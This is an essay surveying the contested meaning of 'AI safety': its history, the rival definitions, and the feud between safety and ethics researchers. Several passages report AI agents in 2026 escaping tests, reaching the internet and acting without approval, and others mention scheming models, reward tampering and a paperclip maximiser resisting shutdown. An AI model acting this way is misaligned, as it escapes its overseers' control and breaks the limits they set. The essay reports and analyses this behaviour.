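# The "AI safety" label and the charge that safety researchers are overcautious

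## What people mean by AI safety, and who is in the debate

AI safety is work meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. People who use the phrase disagree about which harms it covers. Some have in mind hiring software that turns down qualified women, and others a future machine that kills everyone.

The phrase also covers quite different activities. It is the name of a research field that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community with its own training, funding and publishing, largely outside the universities. The phrase also refers to product features, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a bomb. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, observed that even a company's choice of which ethnicities an image generator should depict was now being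 called safety. It can also mean a political demand, as when Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a global slowdown in AI development because he thought the technology was becoming too dangerous. Someone could support one of these and reject the other two, so a person who finds chatbot refusals insufferable might still give money to the research.

### The basic terms

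Much of the argument depends on how large a harm the speaker has in mind, and how soon it might happen. *Near-term harm* is harm that AI already causes or soon could, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss or damage to a user's mental health. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or the loss of critical infrastructure. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered epidemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, since humanity would recover. Because "near-term" refers to timing and "catastrophic" to severity, a single event can be both, such as an AI-assisted attack that took down a national power grid next year.

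*P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Elon Musk, for example, has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at roughly 10 to 20 percent, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. His estimate is hard to compare with anyone else's because "going bad" is not quite the same as extinction and the figure has no date.

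*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, defines it slightly differently, as behaving according to the values of a particular person, institution or group, possibly humanity as a whole. Under either definition, a system that did what a swindler wanted would be aligned with the swindler, which is one reason to distinguish alignment from safety.

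*Effective altruism* is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) explains that the movement began with global poverty and that many of its thinkers later turned to threats to humanity's long-term future, including advanced AI. The movement has funded and staffed much of the work on AI risk.

### How the field got its name

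The worry behind AI safety is much older than the name. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His paper in the journal *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), warned that machines that learn may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, and too fast for the programmers to keep up. One of his examples was a machine for playing war games. If the rules for victory do not match what a country really wants, the machine may win under those rules in a way that destroys the country. Wiener comes first in this history partly because later readers found their own concerns in his work. For example, a post on the web forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, highlights this passage and others that overlap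 with the forum's discussions of AI risk.

According to Burden, most thinking about the subject over the next forty years was speculation. The best-known example came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to build such a system safely. He called this goal "Friendly AI", meaning a system whose actions are on the whole good for humanity. The institute later turned from building advanced AI to studying its dangers, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

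The term "safety" was coming into use around then. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was writing about "AI safety engineering" in the early 2010s. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the previous decade's arguments to a general audience. Bostrom's most famous illustration is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips. A badly chosen goal and great ability are enough to cause this, even without malice. Bill Gates and Musk praised the book, and Burden thinks the publicity may have helped bring in the money and researchers that followed.

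David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and long-time member of this community, argues in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern look more legitimate. The term grouped that concern with ordinary engineering problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, as an example.

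The plan partly worked, but the word "safety" became less specific. Krueger later helped to start the British government's AI Safety Institute, where he and Yarin Gal were the two research directors. Gal described his own work as AI safety but would not have called it "AI existential safety", a phrase that people in Krueger's community had popularised because "safety" alone no longer implied a concern with extinction.

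"Alignment" was originally the narrower and more alarming term. Some of the same people used it for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from killing everyone in pursuit of the wrong goals. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that it had overtaken "safety" as the popular term for technical work on existential risk. More recently, a researcher assured him that they worked only on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger says the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This is one participant's recollection, and his explanation of why people chose "safety" in 2015 is his own interpretation, but the thesis does document the shift to "alignment" by 2021.

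Most of the public first encountered the phrase "AI safety" after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Nerlich (2024), in *AI safety*, searched the news database Nexis for the phrase and found that English-language coverage surged shortly after the launch. Within a year, Britain had held an international AI safety summit and set up its institute, and the United States had announced one of its own. Policymakers used the term without agreeing on what it meant. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, where safety includes protection from discrimination, to a Californian bill concerned mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses.

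By then Yudkowsky wanted a different word. An earlier LessWrong discussion, *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"*, reports that he was steering people towards "alignment". One participant, who taught the subject to undergraduates, preferred "safety" because newcomers understood it. In 2024 Yudkowsky gave Albergotti two reasons for wanting separate names. First, he said, stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to use it for fair loans are different problems, and people think better about different problems when they keep them apart. Second, he said that most people who work on AI bias scorn the idea of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for anti-extinction work in order to stop that work. He and others have also used "AI notkilleveryoneism", which the glossary *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* describes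 as facetious.

The practical reason seems sound enough and does not depend on the accusation. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit long focused on existential risk, made much the same point to Albergotti, saying that people who mean deepfakes should say so. The accusation is harder to reconcile with Krueger's history of the term, in which the people worried about extinction were the first to stretch it.

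Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House blueprint, denies that anyone broadened the word's meaning. She told Albergotti that academics and the trust-and-safety teams of technology companies had defined the field broadly from the start, and that the British institute was the one trying to narrow it. Her account is probably more accurate about the research than about the term "AI safety". Researchers were studying harmful algorithms before ChatGPT, but Krueger and Albergotti both remember them as a separate field, and Albergotti recalls "AI safety" as the everyday term of a small group concerned with catastrophe.

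### Who is in the debate

Krueger imagines future historians trying to make sense of a debate in which AI ethics researchers confuse safety people with accelerationists, accelerationists confuse safety people with ethics researchers, and safety people want to get along with everyone. The confusion is understandable because each group shares some belief with a group it otherwise opposes.

Safety researchers, in the sense most common in this dispute, want to understand and reduce the dangers of advanced AI before anyone builds systems too capable to control. Many also campaign for regulation or a pause. The most eminent of them is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind present-day AI. Effective altruists overlap with this group so much that outsiders treat the two as one. NPR tries to separate them, saying that effective altruists generally fund the research while "safetyists" carry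 it out and call for regulation, but it lists Yudkowsky, who has spent his career on the research, among the effective altruists. Many people who worry about AI are not effective altruists.

AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability, privacy and injustice, mostly in systems already in use. They want companies to answer for biased hiring tools, surveillance, the treatment of workers and the environmental damage from data centres. One of the best known is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Some of them think talk of extinction distracts from present harm. AI ethics and AI safety researchers have quarrelled over this for years, though both are wary of leaving AI companies to police themselves.

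Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few restrictions. They expect it to bring medical advances and higher living standards, and they consider delay harmful. NPR distinguishes the "effective accelerationists", who are optimistic about technology in general, from a more nationalist "tech right" that wants the United States to beat China. Leading advocates include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. Accelerationists agree with some ethics researchers that fears of extinction are overblown but, like safety researchers, they expect AI to transform the world.

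Some sceptics work in machine learning. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has for years dismissed the warnings that the other two now give. Andrew Ng objects to the phrase "AI safety". *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, neither safe nor unsafe, and that only its applications can be dangerous. Ng contrasts it with an aeroplane, which can be so badly built that even a skilled pilot is likely to crash it. Safety researchers would answer that advanced AI is more like the aeroplane than Ng allows. They can point to the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. NPR reports that in these incidents AI agents got onto the internet when they were not supposed to and did things nobody had approved. Ng does not oppose precaution, but he prefers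 the term "responsible AI", which puts the duty on the people who build and use the systems.

AI companies want to build and sell the technology, but their leaders disagree about the pace. The New York Times places Amodei among those who would slow down and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the industry's chips, among those who would speed up. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is in between. Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his position. He signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, sounded calmer by mid-2025, and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow down. Amodei is an example of how loosely the labels fit. NPR considers him aligned with effective altruism, and The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* puts him with the "doomers", a mostly pejorative word for people who warn of extinction or a comparable disaster. He also runs one of the leading AI companies,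 which his critics call hypocrisy.

Governments want the economic and military advantages of AI but also some protection from it, and they differ over how much of those advantages to give up for that protection. President Trump has rejected calls to slow down. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, have sponsored a bill that would let people bring liability claims when an AI system causes harm. In September 2026, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both demanded tight restrictions on AI at a Washington conference. They agreed on little else. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI.

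## The range of concerns and the rival definitions

Even specialists who meet to discuss safe AI do not share a definition of safety. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which covers a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, sorts the participants' definitions into three groups. Some participants defined safety as staying within stated limits, like a driverless car that never breaks the speed limit. Others defined it as withstanding attackers. A third group thought a definition had to start from the people and communities who deal with the system.

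### The engineers' definition

Outside AI, "safety" has a fairly settled meaning. Safety science aims to prevent accidents in aircraft, power plants and other engineered systems. Its practitioners usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) adapts this definition for AI as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

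Risk here is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. If a failure would kill ten people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year, the expected toll is one death per century. Engineers can rarely bring that figure to zero, so they ask whether it is acceptable. Habli considers this a social question more than a technical one, since the answer depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return. The word "use" also matters, because software that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog is a hazard in a moving car but harmless on a desk.

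Engineers also distinguish harms by intent, treating unintended harm as a safety incident and maliciously caused harm as a security event.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to equating safety with alignment because a system can do exactly what its makers want and still be unsafe. Khlaaf's example is a driverless car whose designers want it to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety rule forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if that would make another driver, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reached its lane by cutting people off would meet the designers' requirement but break the safety rule.

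This way of thinking is hard to apply to a chatbot because engineers estimate risk for a particular use, and a general-purpose model has none. Habli says that developers often deliberately avoid specifying one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related criticism of the standard tests for AI models. Many produce fixed scores, whereas an engineer would also want to know how probable the harm is.

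### How the concept widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes the engineers' definition as a baseline and argues that people who talk about AI have stretched the word "safety" far beyond it. The psychologist Nick Haslam proposed the idea of concept creep in 2016 to describe the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. A concept can spread vertically, to milder cases, or horizontally, to new kinds of case. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) uses bullying as an example. In the 1970s the word referred to aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. It then spread horizontally to adults in workplaces, shunning and online abuse, and vertically to acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or were aimed at equals or superiors.

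Fearnley and Habli say that the meaning of "safety" in AI has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice. A discussion paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to consider. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, asked the British government for an "expansive" definition covering harms from car crashes to the erosion of democracy and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies the technology together with the society around it, could limit AI's dangers.

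Fearnley and Habli count extinction as another horizontal extension. Their engineering baseline covers direct and usually physical harm from existing systems, whereas the existential worry is about machines nobody has built yet.

The vertical creep mostly concerns psychological harm. Traditional safety assessments covered only severe cases, such as trauma, or mental overload that could slow a pilot's reactions. Researchers now propose testing how language models affect users' emotional wellbeing, and some safety benchmarks cover offensive language. Fearnley and Habli attribute part of this change to concern for vulnerable people, because a conversation that leaves most adults unaffected may harm someone already in distress.

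They think the technology itself is a large part of why "AI safety" now covers more concerns. Older systems followed fixed rules in closed settings. The control software of a nuclear plant could fail disastrously, but it could not become a lonely user's companion or reject a million job applicants.

This is convincing as a comparison between the language of engineers and that of AI. It is less convincing as a history of the phrase "AI safety", because according to David Krueger the people who popularised it had extinction in mind from the start. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are tracking a move from one setting to another as well as a change over time.

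Extinction is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, because killing everyone harms human health on the largest possible scale. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value, which go beyond physical harm. That answer fits a future in which people survive under the control of machines better than one in which everyone dies. For an engineer, extinction may be new mainly because nobody has failure data from which to estimate its likelihood.

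The boundary is also unclear for bias. Khlaaf, who wants AI researchers to use engineering terms strictly, gives biased output from a language model as an example of a hazard, on the grounds that it may lead to physical or mental injury.

### What the wider meaning brings and costs

Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the creep is good or bad overall. One benefit they see is that people who manage risk consider more of what can go wrong, including how different harms interact and the trade-offs between them.

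They also expect it to improve safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. Now that "safety" can refer to almost any harm, a developer writing a safety case has to specify which harms it covers and who would suffer them. Developers of advanced AI differ in which harms they choose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that some safety research treats any catastrophic harm as relevant, while other work concentrates on models that scheme, meaning they hide their real aims. Some definitions omit the lesser harms that misalignment could cause, which may be reasonable for a single document if readers can see the omission.

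The problems begin with disagreements inside the field. Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, the director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who said that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". His full remark, in University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), is less hostile than the quotation suggests. He hoped the stretching was an admission that the existential framing had been too restrictive, and wondered whether politicians had simply wanted a neutral word that different factions could gather under. In the same piece, his colleague Brent Mittelstadt made the opposite complaint, that the summit had defined safety narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and had effectively ignored a decade of research on existing systems. The two remarks are compatible if the declaration used broad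 language while the summit kept to a narrow agenda.

Fearnley and Habli also worry that a discipline responsible for every bad outcome may handle none of them well, and that if everything is a safety issue, the word "safety" no longer guides anyone's work. They mention "safetywashing" too, where a developer who blurs safety with other good qualities can present an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

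### The argument for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want the field to accept the broad meaning and organise itself around it. They call their definition the Safety Conception. A research project belongs to AI safety, on this definition, if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, regardless of the size or kind of harm or when it occurs.

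The Safety Conception does not cover every moral question about AI. Some researchers ask what would make it legitimate for anyone to hold power over others through AI, or how AI might allow new forms of political representation, and neither question is mainly about preventing harm. Others work on ways for people to understand and challenge an algorithm's decisions about them. This work falls outside the Safety Conception if its purpose is justice for someone whom the system has already refused a loan, rather than fewer bad decisions in future.

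Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many safety researchers would agree with their definition if asked, but complain that these researchers do not follow it. They distinguish a *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, from an *operative* concept, which determines how they use the word. A chess club might sincerely say that it welcomes anyone who loves the game, but in practice admit only strong players.

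Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw their evidence for the operative concept mostly from how people in the field describe it. The Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, gives as a reason for its existence that powerful misaligned AIs may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduces the subject with the danger that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Wikipedia's article begins with harmful consequences in general, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that people often treat research on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

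The quotations do show a preoccupation with catastrophe, but mission statements record what people profess, so they are weak evidence about practice. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gets closer to practice by examining how researchers present their own papers. It used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in terms of safety. Even papers that found that toxicity filters and other safety measures harmed speakers of African American English presented the harm as an ethics problem.

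Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their definition with two narrower ones. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is about catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, it means applying safety engineers' methods to AI. They ask which definition best explains what typical safety projects have in common, and which would do the most to reduce harm.

They point out that the projects have something in common, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and the same methods often apply to large and small harms. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained them. Researchers who study only one of these problems may miss the common cause. The Engineering Conception has a different weakness, which is that it leaves out philosophical work on why an intelligent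 machine might seek power. That work is not engineering, but it has long been central to the field.

They imagine a research community organised around each definition and ask which would reduce harm most. A community that ranks projects by the harm they would prevent should do better than one that rules out some projects in advance. They also object to gatekeeping. If two teams ran similar experiments on a present-day model, only the team that claimed a benefit for future systems would be doing safety research under the Catastrophic Conception. The researchers most likely to make that claim are those who already accept the catastrophic view.

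One objection to a broad field is that it would neglect catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. A community that ranks projects by harm prevented would still put this work first if it prevented the most harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect, however, that other work prevents more.

This argument depends heavily on an idealised community that can rank every project by the harm it prevents. Such a community would do better than its rivals almost by definition. Real funders have to compare a disputed chance of extinction with a measured gap in hiring rates, and they may favour the harm that is easier to measure. It is not clear that a broader word would help them make that comparison. The argument from common causes seems stronger, because it holds even if funders are bad at ranking projects.

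The two papers also differ on how companies might abuse the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli fear that a broad meaning lets developers pass off general improvements as safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a narrow one lets developers talk about future catastrophe while they resist effective regulation. Both abuses seem possible, so the risk of safetywashing is little help in choosing between the definitions.

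### What safety researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) raise three concerns about equating AI safety with existential risk. It may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it differently. It may lead the public to think the field deals only with existential scenarios. It may also lead people who reject the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general.

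To check whether the equation is accurate, they reviewed the published research. They searched two large databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, for work on AI whose title, abstract or keywords included variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. After screening the abstracts and then reading the full texts, they kept 383.

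Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the type of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that causes a system to make mistakes. The second largest covered a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its decisions, and the third covered badly specified systems. Other groups dealt with weak control over a system's behaviour, dangerous trial and error by learning agents, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change after training. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained the few papers that directly discussed existential risk, along with work on machines that tamper with their own reward signal. Most of the research resembled ordinary reliability engineering, and they conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology.

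The review's method favours that conclusion somewhat. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so searching for it returns many papers on noisy data by people who may not consider themselves safety researchers. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, the unreviewed papers in which much work on advanced AI first appears, and its search ended on 1 November 2023. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a later comparison of 3,555 papers that included preprints from safety laboratories, found that the safety side focused mainly on anticipating risks from AI's capabilities. The earlier review does refute the claim that all AI safety research is about extinction, but it did not test the three worries, which are predictions about how researchers and the public will react.

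Silva and Oduro defined "safety" more narrowly, as research on highly capable systems. They classed the robustness of ordinary models separately, so their definition would have excluded much of the largest group in *AI Safety for Everyone*. By their definition, the share of accepted papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

Little of it was about catastrophe either. Of 2,182 safety papers, 72% were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers (1.3%) were on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Not counting general references to catastrophic risk, 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups. Silva and Oduro see a gap between the field's public arguments and the research it produces. That may be too harsh, since a researcher can work on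 interpretability in order to catch a scheming model one day. But the figures do support Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point that most technical work on safety is not tied to one scale of harm.

### Five cases under four definitions

Some people narrow the word in the opposite direction, to present harms. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI safety is, and ought to be, about the real harms that now fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. It draws on the campaigner Ralph Nader's criticism of the American car industry. Carmakers discussed safety in terms of driver education, law enforcement and road design, which were other people's responsibility, until Nader turned attention to the cars. This history is a good reason for suspicion when an industry defines safety for itself, though it does not show that only present harms matter. *Astra* (2026), a white paper on AI in India,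 lists 37 classes of safety risk and excludes existential and catastrophic risks as too speculative for the country's current circumstances.

The table applies this present-harm definition and three of the others to five cases.

| Case | Safety science | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Present harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects qualified women | No, unless it damages health or property | Yes | No | Yes |
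| A chatbot harms a distressed teenager | Yes, if the injury is severe | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model helps someone to make a bioweapon | The harm counts, but malicious use belongs to security | Yes | Yes | No, until someone suffers |
| AI agents break out of a test | Yes, as a hazard | Yes | Yes, as a warning about later systems | Only if they harm someone |
| A future superintelligence kills everyone | The harm counts, but nobody can estimate the likelihood | Yes | Yes | No |

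None of the five gets an unqualified yes in every column. The teenager's case depends on how severe the harm is. The traditional engineering definition would cover a suicide attempt but not a week of low mood, although vertical creep has brought such milder effects into many people's idea of AI safety.

Companies' safety frameworks for advanced AI treat bioweapons as a leading danger, but bioweapons don't fit the engineers' definition of safety well. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an adversary. A terrorist who asks a model for help making a bioweapon is an adversary, and the resulting deaths would be intended.

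The escaping agents resemble those in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, so an engineer can call such an escape a hazard before anyone gets hurt. Someone who holds the Catastrophic Conception needs the further assumption that the behaviour of present agents is evidence about more dangerous ones.

The Engineering Conception is missing from the table because it classifies research by its methods. It would count an engineer's audit of the hiring tool as safety research, but not a philosopher's essay on superintelligence.

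### The case for a narrower word

The Safety Conception gives the same answer in all five rows, so the label does not distinguish a biased filter for job applications from the end of humanity. Critics of the broad meaning think this matters in practice.

Albergotti compares AI safety with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs, make sure that every product was safe and cut carbon emissions. No agency or profession could manage all that. In his view, the people who try to keep bioweapons out of criminals' hands should not also be responsible for the ethnic diversity of a chatbot's pictures.

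He also has a political argument. Few people want criminals to have bioweapons, but Americans disagree bitterly about content moderation. An attendee at a 2024 meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI told him of a worry that conservatives would come to see all AI safety as "woke AI". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, already saw the mixture as a trick. Solana called the confusion of terms "totally absurd" and said it benefited people obsessed with diversity programmes.

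The remedies differ as well. Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management at Oxford, said in his comment on the 2023 summit that disinformation, bias in public services, cyber-attacks and easier access to biochemical weapons all needed different solutions. This is true of many harms, since a right to appeal against a hiring decision does nothing to stop a bioweapon. But some harms share a remedy. For example, a developer can filter both hate speech and weapons instructions out of a model's training data.

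A defender of the broad meaning can reply that problems can share a label without the same people having to work on all of them. Medicine covers both acne and heart failure, and nobody expects a dermatologist to perform a bypass. This answers much of Albergotti's complaint. It is less help to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who also say that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

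*Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) offers some experimental support for the fear that a wide concept makes grave harms seem less grave. In five studies, 1,819 Americans saw marginal, severe or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. Including milder examples made the harm as a whole seem less serious. None of the studies was about AI, and the result probably applies best to vertical creep, in which a concept expands to include milder forms of the same harm, as when harassment comes to include awkward jokes at work. Ranking a biased hiring tool alongside extinction as a safety concern is different, because the two are separate kinds of harm.

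A narrower word would also not satisfy everyone who dislikes the broad one. A commentary on the 2023 summit in The Conversation objected to "safety" as the overarching theme because it could make regulation look like a technical problem for experts in industry and government, and leave too little room for democratic debate.

Habli wants the term "AI safety" to be both broad and specific. It would cover discrimination and threats to democracy, so that people from many disciplines could contribute, while specialists would keep their established methods for controlling physical and psychological harm. Fearnley and Habli ask researchers and policymakers to be explicit about what they mean by safety. This would help people notice sooner when they have different harms in mind, though it would not settle whether bias or extinction deserves more money.

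## How AI safety and AI ethics became separate camps

AI ethics and AI safety researchers agree that AI companies should not regulate themselves, but they have spent years disputing each other's right to speak about AI's dangers.

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave this sort of dispute a name, *boundary work*, meaning what members of a field do to settle who counts as a legitimate expert. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science differently depending on which rival he wanted to distinguish it from. He presented it as practical and experimental when the rival was religion, and as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when the rival was engineering. Both descriptions were accurate enough.

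Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh apply the term "boundary work" to arguments in AI over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues confer status, and which problems deserve funding. An argument can be boundary work and still be right, as when astronomers exclude astrologers.

### Separate beginnings

AI safety and AI ethics took shape as separate fields in the mid-2010s. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces AI safety to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk, and AI ethics to older research on the social effects of algorithms. AI ethics gained momentum once systems in use began to cause visible harm.

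AI ethics has had two main conferences of its own, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone. As a result, researchers in one group seldom had to convince reviewers from the other.

### The pause letter

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. OpenAI had written that independent review might become important at some point before training future systems, and the signatories answered, "That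 point is now." Bengio and Musk signed, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) puts the eventual number of signatories at more than 30,000.

Three days later, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on the website of DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. The four had together written the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. They argued that the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary. They blamed the fear of such minds on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks, and called that view a dangerous ideology.

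They wanted the agenda to include the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants who face automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs.

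The letter had cited their paper as support. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." UMBAU's essay on the letter, *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, criticizes the signatories for posing as the first people to see the danger and ignoring a long line of earlier critics, including feminist scholars and people inside the industry. The bitterness arose partly because the signatories had used the four researchers' evidence without adopting their priorities.

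The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. The four researchers endorsed the letter's proposal for watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, and its principle that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. They exaggerated when they claimed that the letter addressed none of the harms they listed, since watermarks address one of them, synthetic media. A government could also have ordered both a pause and compulsory disclosure. But the researchers used much of their statement to argue that the signatories' fears did not belong in a serious discussion, which is boundary work in Gieryn's sense.

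They argued in part that the letter exaggerated what AI could do, a claim that has held up poorly given the escapes by AI agents in 2026. Their point about responsibility has held up better, because people still decide to build and release those agents.

Bristow and colleagues record that some safety researchers excluded ethics researchers by dismissing their concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status. Safety researchers also felt badly treated. They said critics had answered them with words like "fearmongering" instead of arguments, and had dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what agents built on them might do. Ethics researchers objected that some of them had suffered professionally for raising concerns, often at companies that later invested in AI safety or at least said they supported it.

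Critics of longtermism extended their argument to the whole field. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres spent ten years among these movements and worked on AI safety. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres told Hendrix (2024) that both AI safety and the leading AI companies came directly out of them. On this account, even the people who warn most loudly of extinction want superintelligence eventually, because they expect it to bring immortality and the settlement of space.

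Safety researchers reply that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. The second reply seems right, because whether a machine would resist being switched off doesn't depend on what researchers hope people will do in space. The history may still be a reason to examine their assumptions more closely.

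### A study of the safety community

In 2022 the technology researcher Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying how these ideas were spreading. Their 2024 paper in *First Monday*, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", describes AI safety as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team started with the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, to find out who did AI safety work. They then analysed four "sites" where the community makes and spreads its ideas. A summary from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, lists these as online community-building (through career advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

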